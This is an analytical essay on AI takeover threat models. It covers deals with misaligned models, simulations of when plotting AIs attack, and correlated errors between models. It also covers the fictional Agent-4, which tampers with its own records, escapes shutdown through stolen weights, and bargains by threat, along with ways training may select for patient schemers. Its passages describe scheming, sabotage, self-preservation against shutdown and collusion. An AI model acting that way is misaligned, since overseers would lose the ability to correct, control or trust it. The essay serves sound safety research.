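### Would it refuse to build its successor?

A misaligned model that works on its successor also faces an alignment problem. If it expects the successor's goals to be very different from its own, it would be building a rival by doing the job well.

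A model facing replacement could refuse to help build its successor, but people would notice, and the company could give the work to another model. It could also do the work badly on purpose. It would have the most reason to sabotage capability research, but people can check that fairly easily by seeing whether the code runs and whether the new model scores higher. They are therefore more likely to catch sabotage there than in safety research, which is much harder to check.

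Competition gives the model another reason to keep building its successor. If it holds back, another company's model may build one first. Human developers keep racing for much the same reason, but also partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real. A model able to build its successor might understand the danger better than they do, which would give it a stronger reason to slow down, but slowing down would help only if models at other companies did the same.

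The model might also never realise that its alignment methods could fail on the next generation. Training rewards productive research, so it may favour models that believe these methods will work. Such a model would build its successor in good faith and discover its mistake too late or never.

A model that recognizes the problem but cannot stop its successor shares humans' interest in preventing that successor from taking over.

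### Why compromise might beat a grab for power

Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that a misaligned AI would usually do better by compromising than by using violence. It could trade within the law, get very rich and spend the money on its own goals. Trying to seize power wastes resources and may fail, and every ally the AI recruits might expose the plan. Barnett thinks compromise could be the better choice even for an AI that was able to win, because humans who are easy to beat pose little threat, so the AI has less to gain by beating them.

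A common reply is that compromise lasts only while the AI is weak. An AI has no selfish reason to concede more to humans than it would lose by fighting them, and that loss shrinks as it gets stronger. A war that set it back fifty years might hardly matter if winning gave it a large part of the galaxy. It would also struggle to convince anyone that it would keep the bargain once it no longer needed to.

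The prospect of replacement makes a peaceful settlement harder for an AI that is strong but expects its advantage to be brief. It may have to use its power before newer systems catch up, and a large, peaceful transfer of power is hard to negotiate in a few years. Barnett accepts that this is a real problem and considers it the strongest argument he has heard for expecting a sudden, violent takeover.

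A model like CoCo-Q will be retired before it is strong enough to profit from breaking a bargain, so compromise looks good for it as long as the humans keep their side. But once it has retired, they may no longer need anything from it, and so may have less reason to do so.

### A deal, and whether the model could trust it

Redwood Research proposes that a company offer such a model a deal. The model would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging its work, report the security holes it knows about, give honest advice, and not try to take over the company. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that looks after the model's interests. The deal needs a foundation because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract themselves. The company would also train the model on documents about the deal, so that it would remember the terms in other conversations.

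The model could direct some of the spending once people had verified part of its work, as long as the spending was harmless. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could search the records for hidden sabotage. The company would have to keep those records, along with the model itself. (Anthropic has already made commitments about preserving its retired models.)

Redwood thinks many kinds of misaligned model could benefit from a deal with humans. Some might want their own comfort, or care about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. Even a model that always wants more resources might accept, because its chance of taking over is tiny and its help against later scheming models could be worth a lot to humans. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that payments of around ten cents a day could be enough for models that dislike risk. Payments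 that small would do little to help a model take over, and a model could easily believe that people would make them.

Larger promises are harder to believe. Redwood draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off because they hide information, cannot divide what they are fighting over, or cannot trust each other's promises. Redwood considers the credibility of human promises the main obstacle to deals with AI systems but is tentatively optimistic about overcoming it.

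A model would have good reasons to distrust an offer of a deal. Researchers often test models in invented situations, and a fake offer would be a good way to get a confession. By default, the model would forget the negotiation afterwards, while the humans would remember everything it had revealed. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that developers can train false beliefs into models, and that current models have no secure source of information. It suggests that models that do AI research themselves may be better able to judge an offer, since they would know how hard a piece of evidence was to fake.

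Several proposals try to make promises more believable. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies announce a special string of text and commit never to deceive a model in messages that contain it. Companies would also compensate models that were harmed by helping humans. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a similar commitment for companies that want models to trust their offers. The *Taxonomy* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and making deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. Evidence of misalignment suits such a deal because people can often verify it at once, whereas they may have to wait years to find out whether a model kept a promise not to attempt takeover.

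If capabilities jump quickly, deals may be useful only briefly. The company might control one model so well that it has no need to offer it a deal, and then find the next model too powerful to be won over by one. A company also has no authority to promise a model a share of humanity's future.

The best-known experiment is only modestly encouraging. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks instead of lying about them, and offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But offering payment had no more effect than letting the model raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So it is unclear whether payment can achieve anything that a good complaints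 process could not.

A model's trust in humans therefore affects how many open attempts we should expect. A selfish model with no role in its successor's training can expect little from that successor. If it also believes that humans will never keep their promises, it loses the main peaceful alternative to attacking.

### Disclosure without an attempt

A model could also reveal its goals without a deal, but it would have little reason to while in service, since its developers would probably retrain or withdraw it. Peter Salib, a law professor whom Transformer interviewed, thinks even a paid confession could be a bad bargain, because the model would lose its chance to take part in whatever came next.

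A model has less to lose after it has been replaced. The *Taxonomy* describes a hypothetical schemer that the company has already taken out of service, leaving it no good way to pursue its goals. In exchange for resources later, it reviews its old work and shows where its copies secretly cooperated to sabotage safety research. This would give people evidence of scheming without a takeover attempt, though the successor might already be in service by then.

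Developers would still have to decide whether to believe a model's confession. Redwood Research warns that a model might offer to make a deal for no particular reason, or that only one of its personas might be scheming. Rewards could also encourage the behaviour they are meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of a company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which a model could take as a reason to scheme and save the evidence. A confession is therefore most useful when it points to something people can check, such as a flaw in an old experiment or an unreported security hole.

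## Simulations of many AI systems choosing when to attack

If many misaligned models are plotting separately, one impatient model is enough to produce a takeover attempt, even if the others would rather do nothing, sabotage quietly or make a deal. The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that the first attempt will therefore come from an unusually overconfident or desperate system and will probably fail. The title refers to a World of Warcraft video in which a player charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

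The 2024 simulations are about overconfident systems, which wrongly believe they are ready to attack. In a 2022 essay, the same blogger had modelled desperate systems, which know their odds are poor but attack because they expect those odds to get worse.

### Desperate systems

The 2022 essay assumes that AI systems are single-minded and have incompatible goals, so only one can win in the end. Even a new version of the same model counts as a rival with different goals.

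To win, a system must defeat humanity and then beat every other AI. If its chance of defeating humanity is *P*, and each of the *N* competing AI systems is equally likely to win the final fight, its overall chance is *P*/*N*. Waiting raises both numbers, so it improves the system's overall chance only while *P* grows by a larger percentage each year than *N* does.

Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at one and grows by 50% a year (invented rates). After six years, *P* is 64% and there are about 11 systems, so the overall chance has risen from 1% to 5.6%. The system does best to wait until *P* stops growing, then attack immediately. If we swap the two growth rates, the overall chance falls to 0.75% in the first year and keeps falling, so the system does best to attack at once. The essay calls this the "kamikaze scenario" and predicts a continuous stream of doomed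 attacks from systems that improve slowly.

In this model, an AI system that improves slowly should attack immediately, whether its initial chance of success is 10% or 0.001%. This conclusion is too strong because the model leaves out whatever the system would get if it stayed under human control.

The essay also describes how a patient system could gain time. It could cause a competing AI to carry out an attack that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people and then fails. People would become wary of new AI systems but keep the ones that seemed safe, including the plotter. In the essay's example, doing this in year 3 halves the plotter's chance of success, but the slower arrival of rivals eventually doubles its overall chance to 2%. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, too many rivals already exist for the plan to be worthwhile. A failed attack could therefore have been caused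 by a system that is still hidden, and a response aimed only at the AI that attacked would help that system.

### Overconfident systems

In the main simulation, 1,000 AI systems are secretly preparing to take over. Each would need ten years to reach some target, such as an 80% chance of victory, but has to estimate how long it needs. The estimates follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. Each system attacks once its estimated time has passed.

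Most of these systems' estimates are roughly right, but the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, after about 3 years in a typical run. When titotal repeated the simulation many times, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years and never came close to 10 years.

We can check this without a simulation. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the highest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution. On average, the highest draw is about (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The distribution is symmetric, so the lowest draw is on average equally far below the mean. To get the lowest draw in years, we multiply this distance by the standard deviation of 2 and subtract the result from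 the mean of 10.

| Plotting systems | Lowest estimate, in standard deviations below the mean | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

(For 1,000 systems the average is a little below the most likely value of 3.8 years, because a few runs contain an exceptionally early attacker.)

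The runs with 10 and 3 systems address the objection that only a few AI systems may be in a position to attack. With 10, titotal puts the most likely first attack at 7.5 years, though the exact figure is about 7.2. With 3, the first attack is about twice as likely to be on time (12.5%) as to be four or more years early (6.7%), though titotal describes the two as equally likely. So a premature attack is still likely with a small group of plotters, but it is often only slightly early.

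The spread of the estimates matters more than the number of systems. Cutting the number of plotting systems from 1,000 to 10 delays the first attack by 3.4 years, while keeping all 1,000 and cutting the standard deviation from 2 years to 6 months delays it by almost 5 years. With a standard deviation of 4 years, some system would usually attack on the first day. titotal considers 2 years generous to the AI systems, since people's estimates on similar questions vary far more, but nobody knows how much AI systems would disagree.

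An early attack could also be more dangerous than the simulation suggests, because the simulation estimates when a system would attack but not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the chance of success reaches 80% in year 10. If it rises from zero by the same amount each year, a system that attacks after 3.8 years has about a 30% chance of taking over. If it doubles every year, that system has about a 1% chance. Early attacks are reassuring only if the chance of success grows roughly as it does in the second case.

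titotal adds that bad forecasters will probably be bad at conquering the world too, which would lower the odds further. But the same essay stresses how uneven AI abilities are, and imagines a system that is superintelligent at mathematics and hopeless at geopolitics. A system like that might badly misjudge how governments would respond and still be very good at breaking into their computers.

### Could a plotter correct for its own optimism?

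Bidders at an auction face a similar problem. The winner is the bidder who most overestimates the item's worth, so winners often pay too much (Armstrong, 2016). Bidders who know this can protect themselves by bidding less.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, apply the same statistics to groups in which any one member can act for everybody. In their model, each member estimates the value of a project with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If the project's true value is −1, the chance that at least one member of a group of four goes ahead is about 50%. They also show that sufficiently rational members can avoid this without talking to each other. Each member works out what the project would be worth if everyone else had rated it lower, and acts only if it still seems worthwhile.

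The systems in the simulation make no such correction. If all 1,000 added six and a half years to their estimates, the first attack would come around year 10. But if ten of them didn't, it would come around year 6.9. Each system would also need a rough idea of how many others were plotting, even though they would all be trying to hide their plans.

Rivalry also gives AI systems less reason to correct for possible overconfidence by holding back. The members in Bostrom and colleagues' model all want the same thing, so none of them minds if another makes the decision. Among rivals, a system that holds back may lose everything to one that attacks.

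### Models released one after another

Real AI systems are released one after another, and the older ones are usually weaker. titotal therefore ran a version in which developers release models over five years. The preparation time a model actually needs falls from 10 years for the earliest to 1 year for the latest, and the standard deviation of estimates of that time falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, by a system that attacked 7.6 years too early.

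Early models have a head start. The last model comes out in year 5 and isn't ready until year 6. By then, some early model with an extremely optimistic estimate has almost certainly attacked.

Models in this simulation attack early because they misjudge how long they need, not because they face replacement. They would do so even if their developers promised to run them forever. Separately, titotal argues that weaker systems may also be more desperate, which would make the first attack even earlier. The simulated dates are not evidence for that argument.

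In one run, the first attack was not premature. titotal used this run to test the objection that takeover might be so hard that even foolish systems would not try it for a long time. Developers release models over 50 years, during which the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 0.1. A late model attacks first, at full strength and with an accurate estimate. When the preparation needed starts at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack is premature again.

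Arithmetic explains the difference, if we assume that the figures fall steadily. The last model is ready in year 51. An early model that needs 100 years would have to underestimate that time by 49 years to attack before then. An error that large is almost five standard deviations and happens about once in two million draws. If the model needs only 70 years, it has to underestimate by just 19, which about one early model in 35 does.

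titotal finds the 100-year case unlikely and adds that it would at least give people more time to catch the plotters. But nothing in the calculation depends on the unit of time. If we divide every figure by ten, developers release models over 5 years, the preparation needed falls from 10 years to about five weeks, and the standard deviation starts at 1 year. The late model still wins, and people have a tenth of the time.

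This rescaled run begins much like the five-year run that produced a very early attack, with models that need 10 years. The important difference is that the early models' estimates are typically off by 1 year in the rescaled run and by 3 years in the five-year run. So if weak systems were even moderately good at recognising that they were not ready, and their successors improved quickly, the first attack could come from a system that was ready.

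### When the systems make the same mistakes

All of these simulations draw each system's error independently. That is much less reasonable for AI systems than for unrelated people, because thousands of AI systems may be copies of one model, and different companies train their models on similar data in similar ways.

Suppose that any two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each error then has a part that all the systems share and a part unique to that system. The unique part accounts for a tenth of the variance, so its standard deviation is 2 × √0.1, or about 0.63 years. The lowest of 1,000 estimates is still 3.24 of these smaller standard deviations below the shared estimate, but that is now only about 2 years.

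| Correlation between errors | Lowest estimate, in years below the shared one | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 0.77 | 3.1 | 6.9 years | about 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 8 years | about 14% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 0 | 10 years | 50% |

When the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.9, a thousand systems are about as likely to produce an extreme outlier as four independent ones. The shared error is now the larger problem, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 years. The systems all attack too early if that error is optimistic, but if it is pessimistic, even the first to attack may be fully prepared.

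Correlated errors also give people less time to react. If the systems' errors are independent, it takes about six and a half years after the first attack for half the systems to have attacked. With a correlation of 0.9, it takes about two years, and exact copies attack at the same time.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three companies built these models separately, so using several developers does not by itself make errors independent.

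The 0.77 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from older models forecasting news events rather than their own chances in a fight. The method also inflates the figure somewhat. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and subtracting the same outcome from two models' forecasts makes their errors look alike even if the models guessed independently.

But the correlation may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap substantially more between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. The systems most able to attempt a takeover might then be the least independent. The finding also weakens titotal's suggestion that successive versions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, should count as separate plotters, because they come from one developer and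 probably share many of their mistakes.

Some alignment researchers go further and expect advanced AI systems to have similar goals. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one or adapt it slightly. A competitor that trains its own, such as a government that distrusts foreign AI, will probably copy a method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, and the earlier model's goals may carry over. By the time smaller and more reckless groups can build such a system, the leaders will be well ahead.

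On this view, the systems are likely to be all aligned or all misaligned. Misaligned ones could easily coordinate and wait for the best moment to act together. They would also lose little by being replaced, since their successors would have much the same goals. No system would then attack early out of desperation or overconfidence, so people might get no warning.

Critics reply that similar algorithms do not guarantee similar goals, because developers adapt models to very different tasks. Even exact copies can conflict if each has selfish goals, and humans are built alike but still fail to cooperate. The critics also expect AI systems to get better at deception gradually, so clumsy groups would try smaller deceptions first and get caught.

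Gradual development may not be enough to produce early, detectable attempts, though. A crew planning a mutiny will usually keep quiet until it is strong enough to win, even if its strength and discontent grow slowly. If AI systems learn to judge their own chances before they learn to take over the world, their first attempt could succeed without any sudden jump in ability. In the simulations, accurate early forecasts likewise let the late model win.

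There is decent evidence that AI systems share forecasting errors, but the case that they share goals still rests mostly on argument. The forecasting evidence alone suggests that 3.8 years is too early for a first attack, even if the simulation's other assumptions hold.

### Sudden jumps, collusion and caution

titotal accepts that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. The essay calls such a jump extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker systems might attack before AI reached the point where it could happen. That second reply is fair, but it requires a long enough period in which AI systems are able to plot and still unable to win. A jump that came soon after systems learned to plot would leave no time for a failed attack, let alone for a response to one.

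According to the essay, thousands of very different AI systems would be too chaotic to collude. Even if 90% of them were perfectly rational, the rational ones could not be sure which others were, and the remaining 10% could ruin the trust between them. A cartel that hunted down reckless systems might be visible to humans, and its members would have a lot to gain by betraying it.

The 2022 essay illustrates the temptation with two systems that could wait and grow together. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of victory. If only one strikes, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. If both strike, each has a 20% chance. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each system does better by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20%. But the gain from betraying a partner that waits is only one percentage point, so a modest chance of punishment would remove it. One reader pointed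 out that a system that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue could agree to make purple ones, or to divide the universe 70 to 30. Others doubted that either system would keep the agreement.

This answer depends on the assumption that the AI systems are independent. It works well if they are very different from each other but badly if they are copies, because copies would have less to fight over and could predict each other more easily.

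The reply about caution is stronger. A careful system might wait until it was 99.999% sure of winning, so even a premature attack would probably succeed. But titotal asks why every AI would be that careful. A pure maximiser would attack at far worse odds. Although titotal doubts that such fanatics will exist, milder versions of the same reasoning could lead other systems to do the same. The least careful system attacks first, so one incautious system in a thousand would be enough to produce a warning. Caution would delay the first attack only if nearly all the plotting systems shared it, which could happen if they all came from the same training.

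### What the simulations take for granted

Every system in the simulations is misaligned and plotting a takeover, so the results don't show whether any such systems will exist. titotal acknowledges this and expects the number of warnings to depend directly on how common they are. If 1% of a thousand systems were plotting, the row for ten plotters would apply, with a first attack at about 6.9 years, and people would have the other 990 systems to help defend them. If the systems were very similar, however, it is more likely that either all or none of them would be plotting.

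The simulated systems also have no way to act except by attacking. They cannot sabotage quietly or make a deal, and each is certain to attack once its estimate runs out. If they had those other options, some would not attack, perhaps including the most desperate.

The simulations also don't include any people. Each run records the first attack and how premature it was, but doesn't model whether anyone detects the attack, recognizes it as an AI takeover attempt, or responds. titotal fills this gap with a story in which people dismiss the first escapes as bad malware, and chatbots that try to hack bank accounts as a nuisance. Then an AI that is supposed to be building a car factory kills several people to hide a secret biological laboratory. Dozens of other systems that had seemed well behaved go rogue at once because they expect to be discovered. Governments introduce regulations, and AI companies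 promise that their newest designs will not rebel.

In titotal's story, a few quiet years pass before an AI meant to make perfume releases a virus that kills several thousand people. The major powers agree to ban nearly all AI development only after this attack. titotal presents this as a case where the warnings work, but people miss the earliest ones, and the ban depends on every AI that attacks before then being too weak to win.

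## Whether a failed early attempt lowers the risk that follows

Outside titotal's story, an early attempt might succeed, leave people less able to handle the next one, or teach them nothing useful. A failed attempt makes the world safer only if people gain more from it than they risked while it was under way.

### An attempt before anyone is ready

An AI system that had only the abilities a takeover requires would be dangerous, even if it was poor at everything else. Sotala points out that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have those abilities. Sotala's candidates for these "crucial capabilities" are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

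How capable an AI must be to take over depends on the defences it faces. An AI that can design a dangerous virus is a bigger threat to a world that is bad at containing viruses. So the date of an attempt matters as well as the strength of the attacker. Suppose the prospect of replacement brings an attempt forward from 2032 to 2028 (invented dates). The attacker is weaker, but people have had four fewer years to work on defences and alignment. The earlier attempt is less likely to succeed if AI abilities would have grown faster than the defences over those four years, and more likely to succeed if the defences would have caught up.

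Small chances of takeover also add up over repeated attempts. If people learn nothing from the failures, twenty independent attempts with a 2% chance each have about a 33% chance of producing at least one takeover. If each failure leads people to cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth, the total falls to about 16%, and if each failure leads them to halve it, the total is about 4%. Most of the danger in a long series of attempts therefore depends on what people do after the first few.

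A failed attempt can still be a disaster, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs". Sotala distinguishes the decisive advantage needed for a takeover from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A major strategic advantage doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war. An AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people even if its takeover failed.

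Sotala adds that such a catastrophe would strain institutions and make it harder for governments to coordinate or plan ahead, so another out-of-control AI project might do even more damage. The hope that a failed attempt lowers later risk depends on people coming out of it better able to respond to the next one, which is plausible after a small failure but much less so after a huge one.

### A discovered AI that fights back

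AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. In one ending of the original, a company called OpenBrain learns that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures admits that having Agent-4 give up so easily was a flaw, and in the new version it fights.

In September 2027, Agent-4 realises that its developers may soon discover it is misaligned. If it escaped on its own, it would have little computing power and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and then joins forces with the leading Chinese model. In October, a memo about its misalignment leaks to the press. The US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's model test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the president orders it shut down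 anyway. By then it is too late to get rid of Agent-4, because it has hidden copies around the world. In November it publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. Over a dozen start using it because they fear falling behind the United States.

The two AI systems still put their chance of takeover at only 10%. They could gather more resources, but the American model would soon overtake them, so they try to provoke a war. Iran attacks a data centre with drones, but the United States responds with restraint and war doesn't break out. The AI systems then threaten to use the weapons they have accumulated and settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of space and leaves humans with Earth and the rest. Humans have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for months to enforce the treaty.

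Nearly every step of the hopeful reading holds in this story. People find out about the AI, the government judges it correctly and acts within weeks, and the takeover doesn't happen, but humanity still loses most of its future. The deal also helps explain why the AI systems were willing to act at 10%. They expected to be able to bargain if they failed, which lowered their threshold for acting.

The story is weak evidence about what would happen, because its author decided the events. Kokotajlo found them a bit too fast and too optimistic, and the author says the deal could equally have collapsed into an attempted takeover. But the story shows a gap in the hopeful reading, which often rests on the assumption that people have beaten an AI once they have discovered it.

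### What could stop a weaker attacker

Agent-4 is superhuman at hacking and biology, but if the pressure from impending replacement is strong enough, a much weaker system could make the first takeover attempt, and that system's flaws would make the attempt easier to stop.

All early systems would depend on computers, networks and electricity, which humans lived without for thousands of years. Shutting these off would do enormous harm, but it could stop an attacker that had not yet secured its own supply. This defence can work only if somebody is willing to switch everything off while the attacker still depends on it, as Agent-4's escape shows.

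Other misaligned systems might also help. If they all have different goals, each loses if another wins, so each has a strong reason to help humans stop whichever system is closest to winning. Humans could survive for a while by playing the systems off against each other. But this defence disappears if the systems are copies of one model or have similar goals, because they would then have a reason to join the attack.

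These replies give good reasons to expect a weak system to lose. They are less useful for judging how much harm it would do first, since destroying things usually takes less skill than controlling them.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that stopping an early attempt with little harm done would help much against a later attempt by a system that could kill everyone. *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides AI development into the periods before and after such a system exists. Any attempt that people survive belongs to the earlier period. Developers can test their alignment methods only in that period, but the methods have to work in the later one, on the first try.

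Their example is a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour tells you little about what he would do with an army. Fooling an AI into thinking it has a weapon that could kill its operators doesn't help much either. An AI that falls for this is not clever enough to be the kind you are worried about, and being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail.

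Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment to Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions across a huge range of cases. Engineers who relied on it to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light would still have failed. The only early signs of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Similarly, a method could control every weak system for years and then fail on a strong one.

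A real early attempt would be a better test than Bob's mock dictatorship or most laboratory experiments, because the AI would have an actual chance of winning and would know it. But a system that tries at 10% odds because it is about to be replaced is in a very different position from one that is 95% sure of winning. Developers might train a model to stop making desperate attempts and leave it just as willing to make one that would probably succeed.

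In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one commenter accepted that the two situations differ but questioned whether the differences matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This criticism of the general argument seems right, because the argument shows that developers must rely on an untested step but not how likely that step is to fail. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open the question of what will happen before the first superhuman system.

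### Would the signs grow gradually?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who took part in the same discussion, expects a long sequence of models, each a little more capable and widely used than the last, rather than a single critical moment. Bob would start as an intern, become a manager, then run a town and later a province. To surprise anyone, Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly the whole time, while still failing at some of his other work.

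Barak thinks it unlikely that one generation of models would become inclined to act covertly, want only to take over the world, and then wait for a later generation to do it. He expects this inclination to change gradually between generations, so people would see failures of growing size. He accepts that people might explain these failures away and that this could end very badly, but in that case humanity would have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

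The prospect of replacement gives Barak's argument some support, since a model that expects its successors to have different goals has less reason to stay hidden for their sake. But the model might, like CoCo-Q, be too weak to attempt a takeover, or it might prefer quiet sabotage. Barak's argument is therefore a much better reason to expect small, visible deceptions than to expect failed takeovers.

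One reply in the *Non-review* discussion is that developers still have to carry their methods from systems that can't win to systems that can, however gradual the change. Another reply to Barak describes how this could fail. Suppose schemers share goals, and every schemer above some level of ability can hide reliably, but takeover only becomes possible at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to keep working up to the second. Schemers just below the first level would be the most relevant, but researchers would often miss them. If a technique made the signs of scheming disappear, researchers couldn't tell whether it had removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it.

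Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He still expects useful insights from current and upcoming models, though one of those insights may be that the problem gets worse with scale.

### The 2020 exchange on failed takeovers

In 2020, alignment researchers debated in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* whether failed takeover attempts would come before a successful one. Evan Hubinger expected similar systems to wait and act together, without warning. He accepted that the prospect of being replaced could make an AI act before it was sure of winning, but thought this unlikely because he expected its replacement to have similar goals. Rohin Shah asked why misaligned goals would be similar.

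Shah, who was the most optimistic about warnings, listed several ways people might get one. In one of them, a competent AI system that is about to be replaced tries a plan it knows will probably fail. But he did not rely on this route, and put much of his confidence in others, such as AI systems that are bad at deception and researchers who demonstrate the problem themselves.

Kokotajlo mainly argued that AI systems may learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are able to win. Shah replied that humans deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and that an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over all the company's money. Kokotajlo answered that the company would then shut the AI down, so the AI would have good reason not to try unless the money bought it some protection, such as a copy of itself running in North Korea.

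By the end, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. Shah accepted that the world might never see a failed takeover before a successful one. He put the chance of seeing one at 20%, mostly because he couldn't rule it out. He put the chance at 60% for harm that would be huge news, such as an AI secretly planning to blow up an enemy's building and doing it, and at 90% for crimes such as embezzlement. These estimates assume no sudden jump in ability, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems capable of that much damage are doing a lot of the world's work.

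Kokotajlo and Shah still disagreed about how people would respond to weak warning shots, such as AI systems embezzling money. Kokotajlo expected these to make institutions moderately more cautious, and thought only something like a failed takeover would make them much more cautious. Shah thought weak warning shots could have a major effect too. If Shah is right, failed takeovers aren't necessary, because lesser incidents would produce most of the same caution at far less risk. They would be necessary only if Kokotajlo is right that lesser harms won't move people enough, and he did not expect failed takeovers to happen.

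### Training can select for patience

When developers see a model misbehave, they usually train the misbehaviour away. This can remove the systems that act early and leave the ones that wait.

Suppose a training method produces aligned models 80% of the time, impatient schemers 10% of the time and patient schemers 10% of the time (invented figures). Developers discard any model that misbehaves and train another in the same way until one passes. The chance that the final model is a schemer falls from 20% to 11%, but any schemer that passes is a patient one, and the chance of ending up with a patient schemer rises slightly, from 10% to 11%. If developers retrain the impatient schemers instead, and half of those only learn to hide their scheming, that chance rises to 15%.

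If impatient schemers are too weak or clumsy to take over, both responses increase the risk of takeover while removing every visible sign of it. One commenter in the debate with Barak thought AI companies were already in a similar cycle, in which a company notices a problem but invests too little in solving it. When the problem starts to hurt the product, the company applies a fix that makes the behaviour rarer. It then scales up a model whose remaining misalignment is harder to detect.

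Developers could do better by treating the impatient schemer as evidence about the training method that produced it. The failed attempt would be useful if it led them to change the method so that it produced fewer schemers, both patient and impatient. Changing the method is harder than retraining one model, and developers would have no direct way to check whether the number of patient schemers had gone down.

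A failed attempt can also lower the risk without teaching anyone how to align AI. After one serious attempt, people might restrict what all AI systems can access, spend much more on monitoring, or stop building stronger systems for a while. Limits on access can hold back a schemer whether or not anyone understands its goals. These responses are the best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their argument is mainly about whether an alignment method that works on weak systems will work on strong ones, and a ban on building strong systems doesn't depend on that.

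How much a failed attempt lowers later risk depends on how far people act on the warning. In the AI Futures story, a model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. In response, the company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress funds research on understanding and controlling AI. A reader found this far too optimistic and guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people to cause such a shift.

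### The break-even point

We can weigh the danger of an early attempt against the value of its failure in one calculation. Let *R* be the risk of a later takeover if no early attempt happens. Let *p* be the early attempt's chance of success, and *g* the fraction by which a failed attempt cuts the later risk.

Without an early attempt, the total risk is *R*. With one, the AI takes over at once with probability *p*. Otherwise people face the reduced later risk, (1 − *g*) × *R*. The total is then

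*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*) × *R*

This is smaller than *R* only if

*p* < *gR* / [1 − (1 − *g*)*R*]

If the later risk is 30% and a failed early attempt cuts it by a fifth, to 24%, the attempt lowers the total risk only if its chance of success is below about 8%. If a failure cuts the later risk by 2%, to 29.4%, the chance of success must be below 1%.

| Later takeover risk | Break-even if failure cuts it by 2% | By 20% | By 50% |
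|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 8% | 18% |
| 80% | 7% | 44% | 67% |

The break-even point can never be higher than *R*. Even if a failed attempt made the world completely safe, it would not be worth running a 40% risk now to avoid a 30% risk later. If a failure makes later takeovers more likely, through the turbulence that Sotala describes or through selection for patience, *g* is negative and no attempt, however weak, lowers the risk.

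This calculation counts only takeovers. We could also count deaths, assuming that a takeover would kill everyone. If the later risk is 30% and a failed attempt cuts it by a fifth, the break-even point barely changes when the failed attempt kills ten million people, but falls from about 8% to about 3% when it kills 300 million. If the failed attempt cuts the later risk by only 2%, it would not be worth 300 million deaths.

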